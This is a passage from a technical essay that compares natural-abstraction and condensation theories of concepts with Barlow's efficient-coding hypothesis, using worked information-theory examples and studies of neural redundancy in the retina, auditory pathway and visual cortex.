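Everyday objects pose a problem for the redundancy condition. An observer cannot tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, because an atom in the same state could belong to a cat or an elephant. Similarly, one arm of a precisely engineered machine might be in the same position whether the machine is digging or travelling. The whole object contains the information, but an observer cannot get it from each of the smallest parts.

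*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* distinguishes two forms of the condition. *Strong redundancy* requires any one part to give about as much information about the latent as all the parts together. A thermometer in any part of a bucket of water at equilibrium shows the temperature of the whole bucket. *Weak redundancy* requires only that the parts still give about as much information when any one of them is left out. 999 rolls of a biased die show its bias about as well as 1,000 rolls do. A dog easily meets the weak condition, since it is still recognisable without one of its atoms.

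A test case in the same work shows how much the two conditions can differ. The latent is a quantity that follows a bell curve, and the observables are 24 measurements of it, each with random noise half as large as the quantity's spread. In this model, n measurements give ½ log₂(1 + 4n) bits of information about the latent.

| Measurements available | Information about the latent | Shortfall from all 24 |
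|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 2.14 bits |
| 12 | 2.81 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 23 | 3.27 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 24 | 3.30 bits | 0 |

The latent passes the weak test with an error of 0.03 bits but does badly on the strong test, with an error of 2.14 bits. A standard remedy is to group the observables into a few large chunks. As the row for 12 measurements shows, two chunks of 12 reduce the strong error to 0.49 bits. Similarly, 1,000 rolls of a die can be grouped into two observables of 500 rolls each, and either half gives a good estimate of the bias. Grouping also helps with the general features of dogs, because one dog may have lost a leg, but any large group will show that dogs normally have four.

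Weak redundancy covers more cases but supports weaker conclusions. The error bound in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem for the weak condition grows with the number of observables, and they have since treated strong redundancy as the usual condition. Wentworth accepts that strong redundancy does not fit most everyday concepts when the parts are very small. He also thinks the weak condition allows too much, since people can recognise a dog with far more than one of its atoms missing. A better rule might require most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms to be enough to identify the dog. The obvious version of this rule fails because information can depend on combinations of parts, so that every 2% sample reveals it but no single part gives any hint of it.

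So the theory still lacks a definition of redundancy that fits a dog at the scale of its atoms. The theory works better for larger parts, since a dog's face, its bark or a piece of its DNA may each be enough to identify it.

### Gaps in the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information describes those abstractions mathematically. They find both plausible, but they think intuition and examples support them better than the theorems do. One of their objections is that changing how one divides a system into variables can create or remove redundancy. Wentworth replies that the local structure of physics strongly favours dividing the world by place.

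They also object that redundancy does not pick out individual concepts. Every part of a gear reveals both its speed of rotation, ω, and its temperature, T. Every part therefore reveals aω + bT for any numbers a and b, yet almost nobody would want a concept for 3ω + 7T. The theory identifies the redundant information as a whole but does not divide it into concepts. Translatability does not solve this problem, because the pair ω and T contains the same information as the pair ω + T and ω − T. Redundancy may therefore be necessary for a good concept, but it is not sufficient. Wentworth largely agreed that the theorems do not support the claim that redundancy picks out individual concepts.

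No one had shown that the redundant information in a system is small compared with the system itself. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called it "basically proven" that such small summaries exist, but noted that the proofs did not address how many dimensions a summary would have. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that this was what needed proving, and Wentworth conceded that his claim had been too strong.

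The early proofs also had weaknesses. Wentworth had first defined redundant information as whatever remains when someone repeatedly discards one variable and redraws it from the others, and he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof sketch for the first theorem about this process was wrong. Other results applied only at infinite distance, which poorly matches ordinary concepts. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed about the infinite limits, and said he had kept the proofs rough because he did not yet know how best to handle finite approximations. The later theorem about mediators and redunds largely resolves this objection because it holds for as few as two observables and has explicit error terms, as in the coin example.

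The objection most relevant to a comparison with efficient coding is that natural-abstraction theory ignores how a mind encodes its information. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a function that scrambles its input so that every input has a different output but nobody can feasibly work backwards. The output contains all the information in the input, so the two are equivalent in information theory, but someone who has only the output cannot use that information in practice. Bob's latent could determine Alice's in this way, and the translatability theorem would still hold even though nobody could feasibly carry out the translation. Wentworth agreed entirely and said that encoding had become the main subject of his work.

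## Can one code remove redundancy and still capture what is redundant?

A natural latent can be one of the units of a code that meets Barlow's standard. The theorems about natural latents leave this open, but an example from Jan Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) shows it. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from that topic's two words, which are *cat* and *dog* for animals and *hammer* and *saw* for tools. One possible result is *dog, cat, cat*.

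Each word taken alone is equally likely to be any of the four, so it has an entropy of 2 bits, and storing the three words separately takes 6 bits. But *dog, saw, cat* can never occur, because it mixes the topics. Only 16 sequences are possible, all equally likely, so the joint entropy is 4 bits and the total correlation is 2 bits. Each word contains the one bit that identifies the topic, so the sequence has three copies of that bit, two of which are unnecessary.

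A better code stores the topic once, as a bit T, and adds one bit for each word. Let T be 0 for animals and 1 for tools, and let B₁, B₂ and B₃ be 0 for *cat* or *hammer* and 1 for *dog* or *saw*. The code for *dog, cat, cat* is then 0100. The four bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the total correlation and the Shannon redundancy are both zero. The topic is also an exact natural latent over the words, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. This code meets both standards because it removes the extra copies of the topic and one of its four bits represents only the topic.

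### Codes that scramble the topic

Other codes remove as much redundancy without having a unit for the topic. One such code replaces T with M, the exclusive-or of T and B₁, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. M is 1 if the first word is *dog* or *hammer*, and 0 if it is *cat* or *saw*. The code is still reversible, since T is the exclusive-or of M and B₁, and its outputs are again four independent fair bits. But no single output gives any information about the topic, so a reader has to compare M with B₁ to work it out.

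Most linear recodings have no unit for the topic, T. A linear recoding is a reversible code in which every output is the exclusive-or of some of the four original bits. There are 15 such combinations, counting each bit on its own. The first output can be any of the 15 and the second any of the other 14. The third cannot be either of those or their exclusive-or, which leaves 12, and similar exclusions leave 8 for the fourth. That makes 15 × 14 × 12 × 8 = 20,160 recodings. None of them has any redundancy, because each pairs the 16 equally likely sequences with the 16 patterns of four bits. Each recoding uses four of the 15 combinations, and each combination appears in the same number of recodings, so only 4 in 15 of the recodings, or 5,376, have T as an output.

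Allowing nonlinear recodings makes a match with the topic even rarer. There are about 21 trillion reversible codes with four binary outputs. All are free of redundancy, but only about one in 1,600 has an output that matches the topic or its opposite. These figures follow from the definitions and do not come from the literature on either theory.

Whitening, which also has many equally good solutions, has the same weakness. In both cases, independence allows a code to have a unit for the concept but does not require one.

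### Minimum-entropy codes

Requiring independence narrows the choice of code much more when the bits are biased. Take two independent bits, a and b, each on 10% of the time. Each has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so together they have 0.938. Their exclusive-or is on 18% of the time and has an entropy of 0.680 bits. A code that sends a and the exclusive-or loses no information, but the separate entropies add up to 1.149 bits, which leaves a total correlation of 0.21 bits. The two are dependent because the exclusive-or is on 90% of the time when a is on, and only 10% of the time when a is off.

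There are 24 reversible codes for two bits, as there were for Barlow's two nerve fibres. Eight keep a and b, possibly swapped or inverted, and have no redundancy. The other 16 replace a or b with the exclusive-or of the two and have 0.21 bits of redundancy. Minimizing redundancy would therefore recover the original pair.

Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison explored this kind of search in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (1989). A minimum-entropy code is the reversible code whose outputs' individual entropies have the smallest sum. Since a reversible code leaves the joint entropy unchanged, the smallest sum also gives the lowest total correlation.

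They wanted independent outputs because these help an animal learn. To learn whether an event predicts a reward, the animal needs to know how often the event normally happens. If the elements of its code are independent, it can calculate this for any combination of them by multiplying their individual frequencies. For example, two elements that are on 10% and 20% of the time will be on together 2% of the time. With 30 on-off elements, the animal needs to store only 30 frequencies to cover more than a billion combinations.

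Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that the knowledge in the brain's models of the world comes from the redundancy of sensory messages.

Whether a minimum-entropy code finds a concept depends on which bits are biased. Suppose that in the topic example, tools come up only 10% of the time and the two words in each topic are still equally likely. T is then the only biased combination of the 15, because all the others include at least one fair word bit. The 5,376 recodings with T as an output still have no redundancy, but the other 14,784 now have 0.53 bits each, so a minimum-entropy code will always have a unit for the topic.

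Suppose the topic is fair again, but *dog* and *saw* are each only 10% likely within their topics. The minimum-entropy codes isolate the three word bits, but the fourth output can be either T or the exclusive-or of T with one or more of the word bits, because mixing a fair bit with an independent biased one gives another fair bit. Only one of these eight options is the topic, although the topic is as much a natural latent as before, since every word still reveals it. Unequal topic frequencies, which Barlow later classed as manifest redundancy, help a minimum-entropy code find the topic, but the number of words that share the topic makes no difference.

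Biased, independent outputs can also be meaningless. Barlow and colleagues showed how to find a minimum-entropy code when the probabilities of the inputs form a geometric progression, which is nearly true of keyboard characters in ordinary text. Suppose there are 128 characters, each 90% as common as the one before. Ranking them from 0 to 127 and writing the ranks in binary gives seven independent digits. The last digit is 1 about 47% of the time, whatever the other digits are. It indicates whether a character's rank is odd or even, which nobody would want a concept for. This digit would not count as a natural abstraction, because a single character has no separate parts that could share the information.

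Barlow and colleagues also proved that a larger output channel can lower the sum of the outputs' separate entropies. Suppose an input is usually blank and takes each of three other values 1% of the time. Two binary outputs are enough to distinguish the four values, but each output has to be on for two of the three rare values, and their separate entropies add up to 0.283 bits. With three outputs, one for each rare value, the sum falls to 0.242 bits, almost exactly the joint entropy. So making a code's units more independent may require more of them, even though this increases the unused capacity.

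*Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (2015) notes that Barlow did not offer a direct method for finding factorial codes in general, and finding minimum-entropy codes was still an open problem that year. *Linear Independent Component Analysis over Finite Fields* (2018) describes progress on two versions of the problem. Arie Yeredor assumed that the observed bits were exclusive-or mixtures of independent sources, and separated the sources by minimising entropy. For nonlinear codes, a newer method comes within a small constant of the minimum on average as the number of possible inputs grows.

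In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (1992), Jürgen Schmidhuber trained each unit of a network to be hard to predict from the others. He expected this to make each unit extract an "abstract concept" independent of those the other units extract. The fair-bit example shows why this might not happen. In the code that replaces T with M, every unit is completely unpredictable from the other three, so the training objective would not favor changing the code.

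### A score for answering questions

The codes with T and with M are equally good for reproducing all three words, but they differ when someone wants to know only one or two of the words. Ordinary compression ignores this difference, and Abram Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) explains how it can mix separate facts together. Suppose that sunny, cloudy and rainy days are equally common. Each day's weather then carries about 1.585 bits, and a binary record can approach this limit only by encoding several days as a group. Five days have 243 possible sequences, which fit into 8 bits, or 1.6 bits a day. But a reader who wants to know only Tuesday's weather may have to decode the whole group.

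Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) scores a code by how much of it a reader needs to answer questions about any part of the data. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares such a code to the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. A notebook on differential equations might have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If the clerk instead copied the equations into a separate notebook for each subject, the clerk would have to carry them twice whenever a visitor asked about both.

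In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents. Every latent Λ_S has a scope S, the set of observables it is about. The latents whose scopes include an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. To answer a question about a set of observables Q, a reader consults every latent whose scope overlaps Q. The simple score is the total entropy of those latents:

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S), summed over every S that overlaps Q.

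The score can't be lower than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the observables in question, because the latents have to determine them. The table gives the score in bits for four codes that store the three words. The first three codes are Kirchner's. In the misfiled code, the topic's scope includes only words 2 and 3, so the latent for word 1 has to contain the whole word. In the scrambled code, which uses M, a reader needs both M and B₁ to find the topic, so both have all three words in their scope.

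| Question about | Lowest possible score | Whole words | Topic stored once | Topic misfiled | Topic scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Word 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only the code that stores the topic once has the lowest possible score for every question. The scrambled code does equally well on a question about all three words, but a question about word 2 alone requires an extra bit, because the reader has to learn B₁, which is about word 1, to find out the topic.

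The score is also much more selective than independence. Of the 20,160 linear recodings, only 192 have the lowest possible score for every question, and all of them have the topic as an output. Each word has 2 bits, so to reach that score, a reader must be able to get it from just two outputs. Three words would need six outputs if they shared none, but the code has only four, and the topic is the only information the words can share. The 192 recodings differ only in the order of their outputs and in whether, for each word, *hammer* has the same label as *cat* or *dog*.

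The score also distinguishes T from M when the topic is fair and the words are biased. Minimum entropy can't distinguish them in this case, but a question about word 2 still takes 0.47 more bits with M.

### The two parts of the score

A code can score badly because its latents repeat one another or because they contain information irrelevant to the question. The excess over the lowest possible score is the sum of these two costs:

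score(Q) − H(X_Q) = TC(latents consulted) + H(latents consulted | X_Q).

This follows from adding and subtracting the joint entropy of the latents. The sum of their separate entropies exceeds their joint entropy by the total correlation. Because the latents determine X_Q, their joint entropy exceeds H(X_Q) by the uncertainty about them that remains once X_Q is known.

The total correlation is code redundancy, which efficient coding aims to remove. The remaining uncertainty is the kind of redundancy error that Wentworth and Lorell use. For a question about a single word, it measures how much is still unknown about the latents whose scope includes that word once the word is known. Storing whole words leaves no such uncertainty, but it repeats the topic when a question covers more than one word. The scrambled code has no total correlation, but its latents fail the redundancy test because word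 2 does not determine B₁. So a code has to satisfy a condition from each theory to score well on every question.

Eisenstat also defines a more lenient score, the conditioned score, which uses the entropy of each latent given the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own. A reader who consults a narrow latent always consults these wider ones too, so the code can use them to shorten the narrow one. A *perfect condensation* is a set of latents whose conditioned score equals H(X_Q) for every question. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that the excess in the conditioned score splits the same way, except that dependence between latents counts only if the wider latents do not explain it.

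In a perfect condensation, both parts of the excess are zero, so two conditions hold. First, any single observable in a latent's scope determines that latent. Second, given the latents with wider scopes that contain its own, each latent is independent of all others except those with narrower scopes inside its own. If the simple score also equals H(X_Q) for every question, the latents are fully independent, so they form a factorial code.

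### Why two condensations agree

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observables contain the same concepts in the following sense. For any scope, the latent with that scope and all the latents whose scopes contain it form a group. This group in one condensation determines the corresponding group in the other, and vice versa.

The individual latents do not have to match. Alice might label *hammer* like *cat*, so that her latent for word 1 is B₁, while Bob labels it like *dog*, so that his is the exclusive-or of T and B₁. These two bits are independent, but Alice and Bob also both have the topic, and anyone who knows the topic can convert one bit into the other.

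The theorem that a mediator determines a redund explains why the groups must match. Suppose Alice has a latent whose scope is words 1 and 2. Either word determines it, so it is a redund over those words. In Bob's condensation, the two words are independent given the latents whose scopes include both. Those latents together are therefore a mediator, so they determine Alice's latent. If Alice's latent instead has a scope of three words, the same argument shows that it is a function of Bob's latents covering words 1 and 2, and also of his latents covering words 2 and 3. These two groups are independent given the latents that cover all three words, so the latents covering all three determine Alice's.

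For imperfect condensations, Eisenstat proved a bound on how much uncertainty about one set of latents can remain once the other is known. Like Wentworth and Lorell's result, the theorem can show that two people share something more abstract only if they already agree about the observables. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers natural-abstraction theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. But Demski points out that the current mathematics of condensation also has a correct answer in many cases, apart from differences in labelling.

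### Natural latents and condensations

A natural latent can always be turned into a condensation. Let the natural latent Λ have every observable in its scope, and let each observable be its own latent with only itself in scope. The conditioned score for a question Q is then H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xᵢ | Λ) over the observables in Q. Its excess is

score(Q) − H(X_Q) = [ΣH(Xᵢ | Λ) − H(X_Q | Λ)] + H(Λ | X_Q).

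The bracket is at most the mediation error of Λ, and the last term is at most its redundancy error. If Λ is an exact natural latent, both errors are zero and the condensation is perfect. If Λ is approximate, the excess is at most the sum of the two errors.

In the other direction, a perfect condensation always contains a weak natural latent, one that an observer can still work out when any single observable is missing. This latent is the combination of all the latents with more than one observable in their scope. Each remaining latent is about a single observable, so the observables are independent given the combination. If one observable is missing, every latent in the combination still has at least one other observable in its scope, which is enough to determine it.

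The combination need not be a strong natural latent, which must be recoverable from any single observable. Suppose each word in the topic example can be in English or French. One coin toss sets the language of words 1 and 2, and another sets the language of word 3. The topic has all three words in its scope, and the shared language has only the first two. Together, the topic and the shared language explain all the dependence between the words, but word 3 gives no information about the language of words 1 and 2.

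These three words have no exact strong natural latent, because any mediator would have to determine the language that words 1 and 2 share, and any redund would have to be a function of word 3. Condensation handles this case by keeping two latents with different scopes. If all the shared information has the widest scope, as in the original example, the combination is a strong natural latent.

Using scopes answers part of Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection that redundancy does not divide information into separate concepts. Condensation can distinguish a topic from a language because different words carry them. But it treats the speed and temperature of a gear as a single latent because they have the same scope.

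### Where condensation falls short

Some data have no perfect or even approximate condensation. Demski explains that variables can interact in ways that can't be seen in any pair of them. An example is the three pixels in which the first two are independent and the third is black exactly when they differ. Any two of these pixels are independent, so any latent that each could determine on its own would be constant. In a perfect condensation each pixel would therefore need its own latent, and a question about all three would take 3 bits, although the pixels have only 2 bits of information. A factorial code can send the first two pixels and leave out the third. So a code can remove redundancy even where the data have no shared information for a concept to capture.

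Requiring a single observable to determine a latent is also too strict for most data, such as the rolls of a biased die. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a looser standard called *almost perfect condensation*, in which any sufficiently large group of observables from a latent's scope must determine it nearly exactly. This resembles the rule Wentworth wanted for recognising a dog from a small share of its atoms. Eisenstat's example is a bag of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two dice and each die contributes to many observations. A large enough collection of sums reveals a die's bias, though no single sum does.

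Two almost perfect condensations should have latents that match one to one if the latents' scopes are different enough. Without that condition, a small set of latents from one condensation still determines each latent in the other. In Eisenstat's example, two people summarise a random walk by recording its position at different times. Their records do not match entry by entry, but a few entries in one give a good idea of any entry in the other.

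Visual scenes may not meet the condition about scopes. A latent for the overall shape of a tree covers a large area, and a latent for one of its branches covers a smaller area inside it. If the branch is large, an observer may not be able to judge the tree's shape without looking at the branch, so the two latents are hard to separate. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples than the dice, and ways to handle structure at many scales at once.

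The theory also depends on how people use the information. If every visitor to the information desk asked a single question, storing whole words would be as good as storing the topic once, since a question about one word takes 2 bits to answer with either code. Demski thinks it is hard to justify the assumption that visitors ask several questions at once, except by its results, and suggests penalizing storage as well as reading. If only storage mattered, the best code would compress everything together. If only the amount read to answer single questions mattered, it would store a separate answer to each. Demski expects something more like concepts to emerge between these extremes.

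Condensation ignores how much computation is needed, and it has no general method for finding good latents, just as Barlow had none for finding factorial codes. Kirchner has tried the score on features from language models and had to choose how to assign their scopes. Measuring which words each feature correlates with gave the right scopes in the topic example, but Kirchner did not consider this much of a justification for using the method elsewhere.

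## How redundant are real sensory neurons?

A brain could remove redundancy from its code and still have a unit for every concept, but real brains may not do this. Researchers have measured redundancy in several animals, from the eye to the cortex, and found anything from near independence to more than sixfold duplication. The results vary partly because the studies used different animals and stimuli, and partly because they measured redundancy in different ways.

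### Redundancy about a stimulus

Most of these studies compare the information that cells carry about a stimulus separately with the information they carry together. If R₁, …, Rₙ are the responses of n cells and S is the stimulus, the redundancy is

Red = ΣI(Rᵢ;S) − I(R₁, …, Rₙ;S).

A positive value means that the cells repeat some of one another's information, and a negative value means that they are synergistic. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, in *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway*, show that this redundancy is the difference between two total correlations:

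Red = TC(R₁, …, Rₙ) − TC(R₁, …, Rₙ | S).

The first term is the dependence among the responses across all stimuli. The second is the dependence that remains when the stimulus stays the same, for example because two cells share a noisy input. If the cells are independent given the stimulus, the stimulus is a mediator between them, and the redundancy equals their total correlation.

Suppose two cells each copy one of the two pixels that agree 90% of the time, and the stimulus is the shade of the surface behind them. Each cell carries 0.70 bits about the shade, and together they carry 0.87 bits, so the redundancy is 0.53 bits. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, divide the redundancy of a pair by the information in whichever cell has less. The result is 0 when the cells carry independent information and 1 when one cell adds nothing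 to the other. For the two pixel cells it is about 0.76.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about redundancy. In 2001 Nirenberg and colleagues concluded that retinal ganglion cells act largely as independent encoders. Puchalla and colleagues point out that this analysis covered only noise correlations, the dependence that remains when the stimulus is fixed. The two pixel cells have no noise correlations, so by that standard they would count as independent even though they share three quarters of their information.

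### The retina

In macaques, ganglion cells are much less redundant than the receptors that feed them. Doi, Gauthier and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Coding of Spatial Information in the Primate Retina*, used recordings from three retinas to map how strongly each cone drives each ganglion cell of the four most common types. There were nearly six cones for every ganglion cell. They then calculated how much information about natural images this wiring would preserve, and compared it with the best possible wiring with the same number of cells, total response variance and total connection strength. The real wiring preserved 59% of the information in the cones and the best wiring preserved 75%, so the retina is about 80% efficient.

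They also calculated what share of one cell's information the other cells of its type also carry. The average was 86.5% for cones and 28.7% for ganglion cells. With the best wiring, the ganglion cell average was 26.3%, so the most efficient code in this model is not factorial. Because neurons are noisy, some overlap between them protects the information.

Doi and colleagues calculated these figures from measured connections and did not record the cells' responses to the natural images. Their model leaves out time and treats the cells as linear and the signals as Gaussian, which they acknowledge is wrong to some degree. As with whitening, many different wirings are equally efficient. One chosen at random looked nothing like the retina's, but the closest match resembled it fairly well. The overlap between the connections from any given pair of cones is the same in all the optimal wirings, and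 on average the real connections matched this prediction.

Ganglion cells in the salamander seem to be far more redundant. Puchalla and colleagues played 12 natural movie clips to isolated retinas and measured redundancy directly from the responses of 1,838 pairs of cells. Most pairs were nearly independent, even when the cells were close together, but some neighbours shared as much as 50% of their information. About 40% of nearby pairs shared more than 5%, and so did some pairs up to 500 micrometres apart, although a typical receptive field centre has a radius of only about 100 micrometres. They estimated that each cell shares information with about 114 others, given the density of cells in the retina.

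A typical cell's overlaps with all its neighbours add up to about 11 times the information in the cell itself. Puchalla and colleagues concluded from this that the ganglion cells represent visual information about ten times over. They did not measure the information in a whole population, though. They extrapolated from pairs by assuming that the overlaps are spread evenly, so that every new cell repeats the same fraction of what the existing cells carry. If each cell has one unit of information and each pair shares a tenth of a unit, the total for n cells follows the rule

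Iₙ₊₁ = 0.9Iₙ + 1.

This levels off at 10 units, so 100 cells would carry only as much as 10 independent ones.

The same overlaps between pairs could give a very different total. Suppose the shared tenth is the same information in every cell and the other nine tenths are unique to each cell. The right-hand column below shows the results for this case, calculated from the definitions.

| 100 cells with one unit of information each | Overlaps spread evenly | One part common to all cells |
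|---|---|---|
| Overlap between any two cells | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of one cell's overlaps with the others | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Information in the whole group | 10 | 90.1 |
| Redundancy of the group | 10-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Share of a cell's information that the others also carry | Almost 100% | 10% |

A retina could not match the right-hand column exactly, because redundancy falls with distance. But the tenfold figure clearly depends on how we assume the overlaps are arranged. The last row uses the same measure as the macaque study, where the share was 28.7%. The macaque and salamander results conflict less than they seem to, because the macaque study counted only cells of the same type, whose receptive fields overlap relatively little, while the salamander study counted neighbours of every type.

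Correlations in natural scenes explain little of the redundancy in the salamander retina. When Puchalla and colleagues replaced the movies with a checkerboard whose squares flickered independently, the sum of a cell's overlaps hardly changed, at 10.8 times the cell's own information. Most of the overlap must come from the retina's circuits, which feed the same signals to many ganglion cells. This is hard to explain if the retina's only purpose is to remove redundancy. Puchalla and colleagues suggest that duplication could protect vital information from noise or make important features easier to extract later, but they add that it may have no use.

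Marre, Botella-Soler and colleagues (2015), in *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, showed a dark bar moving at random to salamander and guinea pig retinas and reconstructed its path from the activity of large groups of cells. They used a linear decoder, which adds a fixed waveform to its estimate each time a given cell fires. Groups of fewer than ten cells provided nearly as much information as the sum of what each cell provided separately. In larger groups, the sum was well above what the whole group provided, 6.4 times as much for 123 salamander cells and 6.6 times as much for 140 guinea pig cells.

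Six groups with no cells in common could also each reconstruct the path, with a correlation of at least 0.85 between the reconstructed and true paths, compared with 0.93 for all the cells together. In natural-abstraction theory, the bar's position is only roughly a redund over these six groups, because a correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the variance unexplained.

The simple stimulus probably contributed to this result. Only the bar's position changed, so the cells had nothing else to carry information about. Cells that duplicate one another when a single bar moves might respond to different features of a forest. The experiment shows that the retina can represent one variable many times, but it doesn't establish that the retina is sixfold redundant during natural vision.

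Pitkow and Meister (2012), in *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells*, found that ganglion cells decorrelate the visual input, typically firing precisely timed bursts separated by complete silence. But *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* (2023) reports that ganglion cells in awake mice generally have a high baseline of activity, whereas many cells in isolated retinas are silent most of the time. This counts against Barlow's idea that sensory neurons economise on impulses more than it counts against independence between cells, because a cell can fire often without repeating the information its neighbours carry.

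Redundancy reduction may also begin before the ganglion cells. *A heterogeneous population code at the first synapse of vision* (2026) measured the signals that cones send into the retina of living animals and found that the relation between light and response varies locally from cone to cone. This variation makes the cones less redundant than the correlations in natural scenes would suggest. If macaque cones vary in the same way, the 86.5% figure is probably too high.

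### From one stage to the next

Two years before the salamander results, Simoncelli (2003), in *Vision and the statistics of the visual environment*, replied to critics of efficient coding who pointed to dependence between neurons. Most of their evidence came from experiments with unnatural stimuli, and the hypothesis does not directly apply to those. More importantly, Simoncelli argued, the hypothesis is only that sensory systems tend toward independence, and the constraints of neural processing may prevent them from reaching it. It is more realistic to expect dependence to fall at successive stages of a sensory pathway.

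This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any remaining redundancy to constraints. But the hypothesis still makes a testable prediction, and the calculated fall in redundancy from 86.5% in macaque cones to 28.7% in ganglion cells agrees with it. The salamander results don't settle the matter, because Puchalla and colleagues recorded only from ganglion cells, and the salamander's cones might be even more redundant.

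Visual signals travel from the retina to the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. Dan, Atick and Reid (1996), in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, recorded single cells there in anaesthetised cats shown *Casablanca* and other films. At low spatial frequencies, the power of natural scenes is inversely proportional to the square of the temporal frequency, so it drops 25-fold between 3 and 15 cycles per second. Over the same range, the power of the cells' responses varied by only about 10%, so the output was almost white.

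As a control, they showed the cats white noise, which has equal power at every frequency. The responses then had more power at higher frequencies. The cells therefore amplify fast changes, which roughly cancels the excess of slow changes in natural scenes but does not flatten the spectrum of every input. The experiment is good evidence of whitening, but it concerns only correlations between a single cell's activity at different times, so two cells could each have a white output and still be exact copies of each other.

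Experiments on hearing provide a more direct comparison between stages. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues played natural and modified bird calls to anaesthetised cats. They recorded 16 cells in the inferior colliculus, in the midbrain, and 19 in the primary auditory cortex, two stages later. Cells in the colliculus carried more information individually, but much of it overlapped. The information in the cortical cells added up almost as it would for independent cells. When the researchers looked at single spikes, the difference in redundancy became significant only in groups of more than ten cells, so a study of pairs would have missed it.

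In *Reduction of Information Redundancy in the Ascending Auditory Pathway*, Chechik, Anderson and colleagues (2006) also included recordings from the auditory thalamus, and found that the colliculus was substantially more redundant than either the thalamus or the cortex. Its redundancy was largely related to its cells' preferred sound frequencies. Simoncelli's version of the hypothesis predicts this drop in redundancy after the colliculus, which was measured with natural sounds.

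The earlier comparison used only a few cells, and the researchers did not record them all at the same time. They therefore had to assume that the cells were independent given the sound, which leaves out any redundancy or synergy from shared noise.

The cortical cells also carried less information than cells in the colliculus. They carried about a tenth as much about the acoustic details of short segments, but half as much about which sound was playing. A listener can often identify a bird from any of several parts of its call, so a sound's identity is closer than its acoustic details to a concept in the sense used in natural-abstraction theory. The cortex may therefore lose a larger fraction of the local detail than of the shared information. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment did not test whether the remaining information was redundant across the parts of each call.

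### The visual cortex

The evidence from the primary visual cortex, or V1, is harder to interpret. In 2001 Reich and colleagues recorded neurons there while macaques viewed flickering checkerboards. Simoncelli describes the responses as nearly independent, while Puchalla and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence of extensive redundancy, up to about 50% between pairs of neurons. Both descriptions could be fair if most pairs shared little information and a few shared a lot, as in the salamander retina.

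Critics of efficient coding also point out that V1 has far more neurons than the retina has ganglion cells, which looks like an increase in redundancy. Simoncelli replies that this argument assumes every neuron has the same coding capacity. Cortical neurons tend to fire less often than ganglion cells, so the same information can be spread over more of them without duplication. Similarly, some of Barlow's minimum-entropy codes need extra outputs to make the outputs more independent.

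Researchers can now record thousands of neurons at once, but these recordings do not yet settle how redundant V1 is. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses of 11,523 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex to 32 natural images. It takes 5 bits to specify one of 32 images. On average, a random group of 71 neurons was enough to halve the uncertainty about which image the mouse was seeing, and 513 neurons provided 99% of the 5 bits. For 32 striped patterns at different angles, the numbers were 63 and 613, out of 8,991 neurons.

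At that rate, the 11,523 neurons could form 22 separate groups, each identifying the image almost perfectly. The analysis assumes that the neurons are independent given the image, which makes the image a mediator between the groups. The image is also nearly a redund, since one group leaves only about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about it. Under the independence assumption, then, the image's identity is an approximate natural latent over the groups.

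This is less impressive than it sounds, because the neurons could carry at most 5 bits about which of the 32 images was shown. If 20 neurons each carried half a bit, the separate amounts would add up to 10 bits, twice the maximum, so some redundancy would be unavoidable. Li and colleagues found the same rapid levelling off in simulated neurons whose responses to each stimulus they had chosen independently at random. Redundancy about 32 images therefore doesn't imply that the neurons would duplicate one another across the full variety of natural scenes. The independence assumption also reproduced the correlations between neurons less accurately for natural images than for stripes.

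Sparse coding is another reason to think that V1 removes redundancy, because it produces filters that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much redundancy such filters remove. Earlier estimates of the gain over methods that remove only pairwise correlations had ranged from less than 5% to more than 100%. They compared filters tuned to particular orientations with a random transformation that removes pairwise correlations, using patches of colour and grey photographs. The oriented filters reduced redundancy by only about 3% more.

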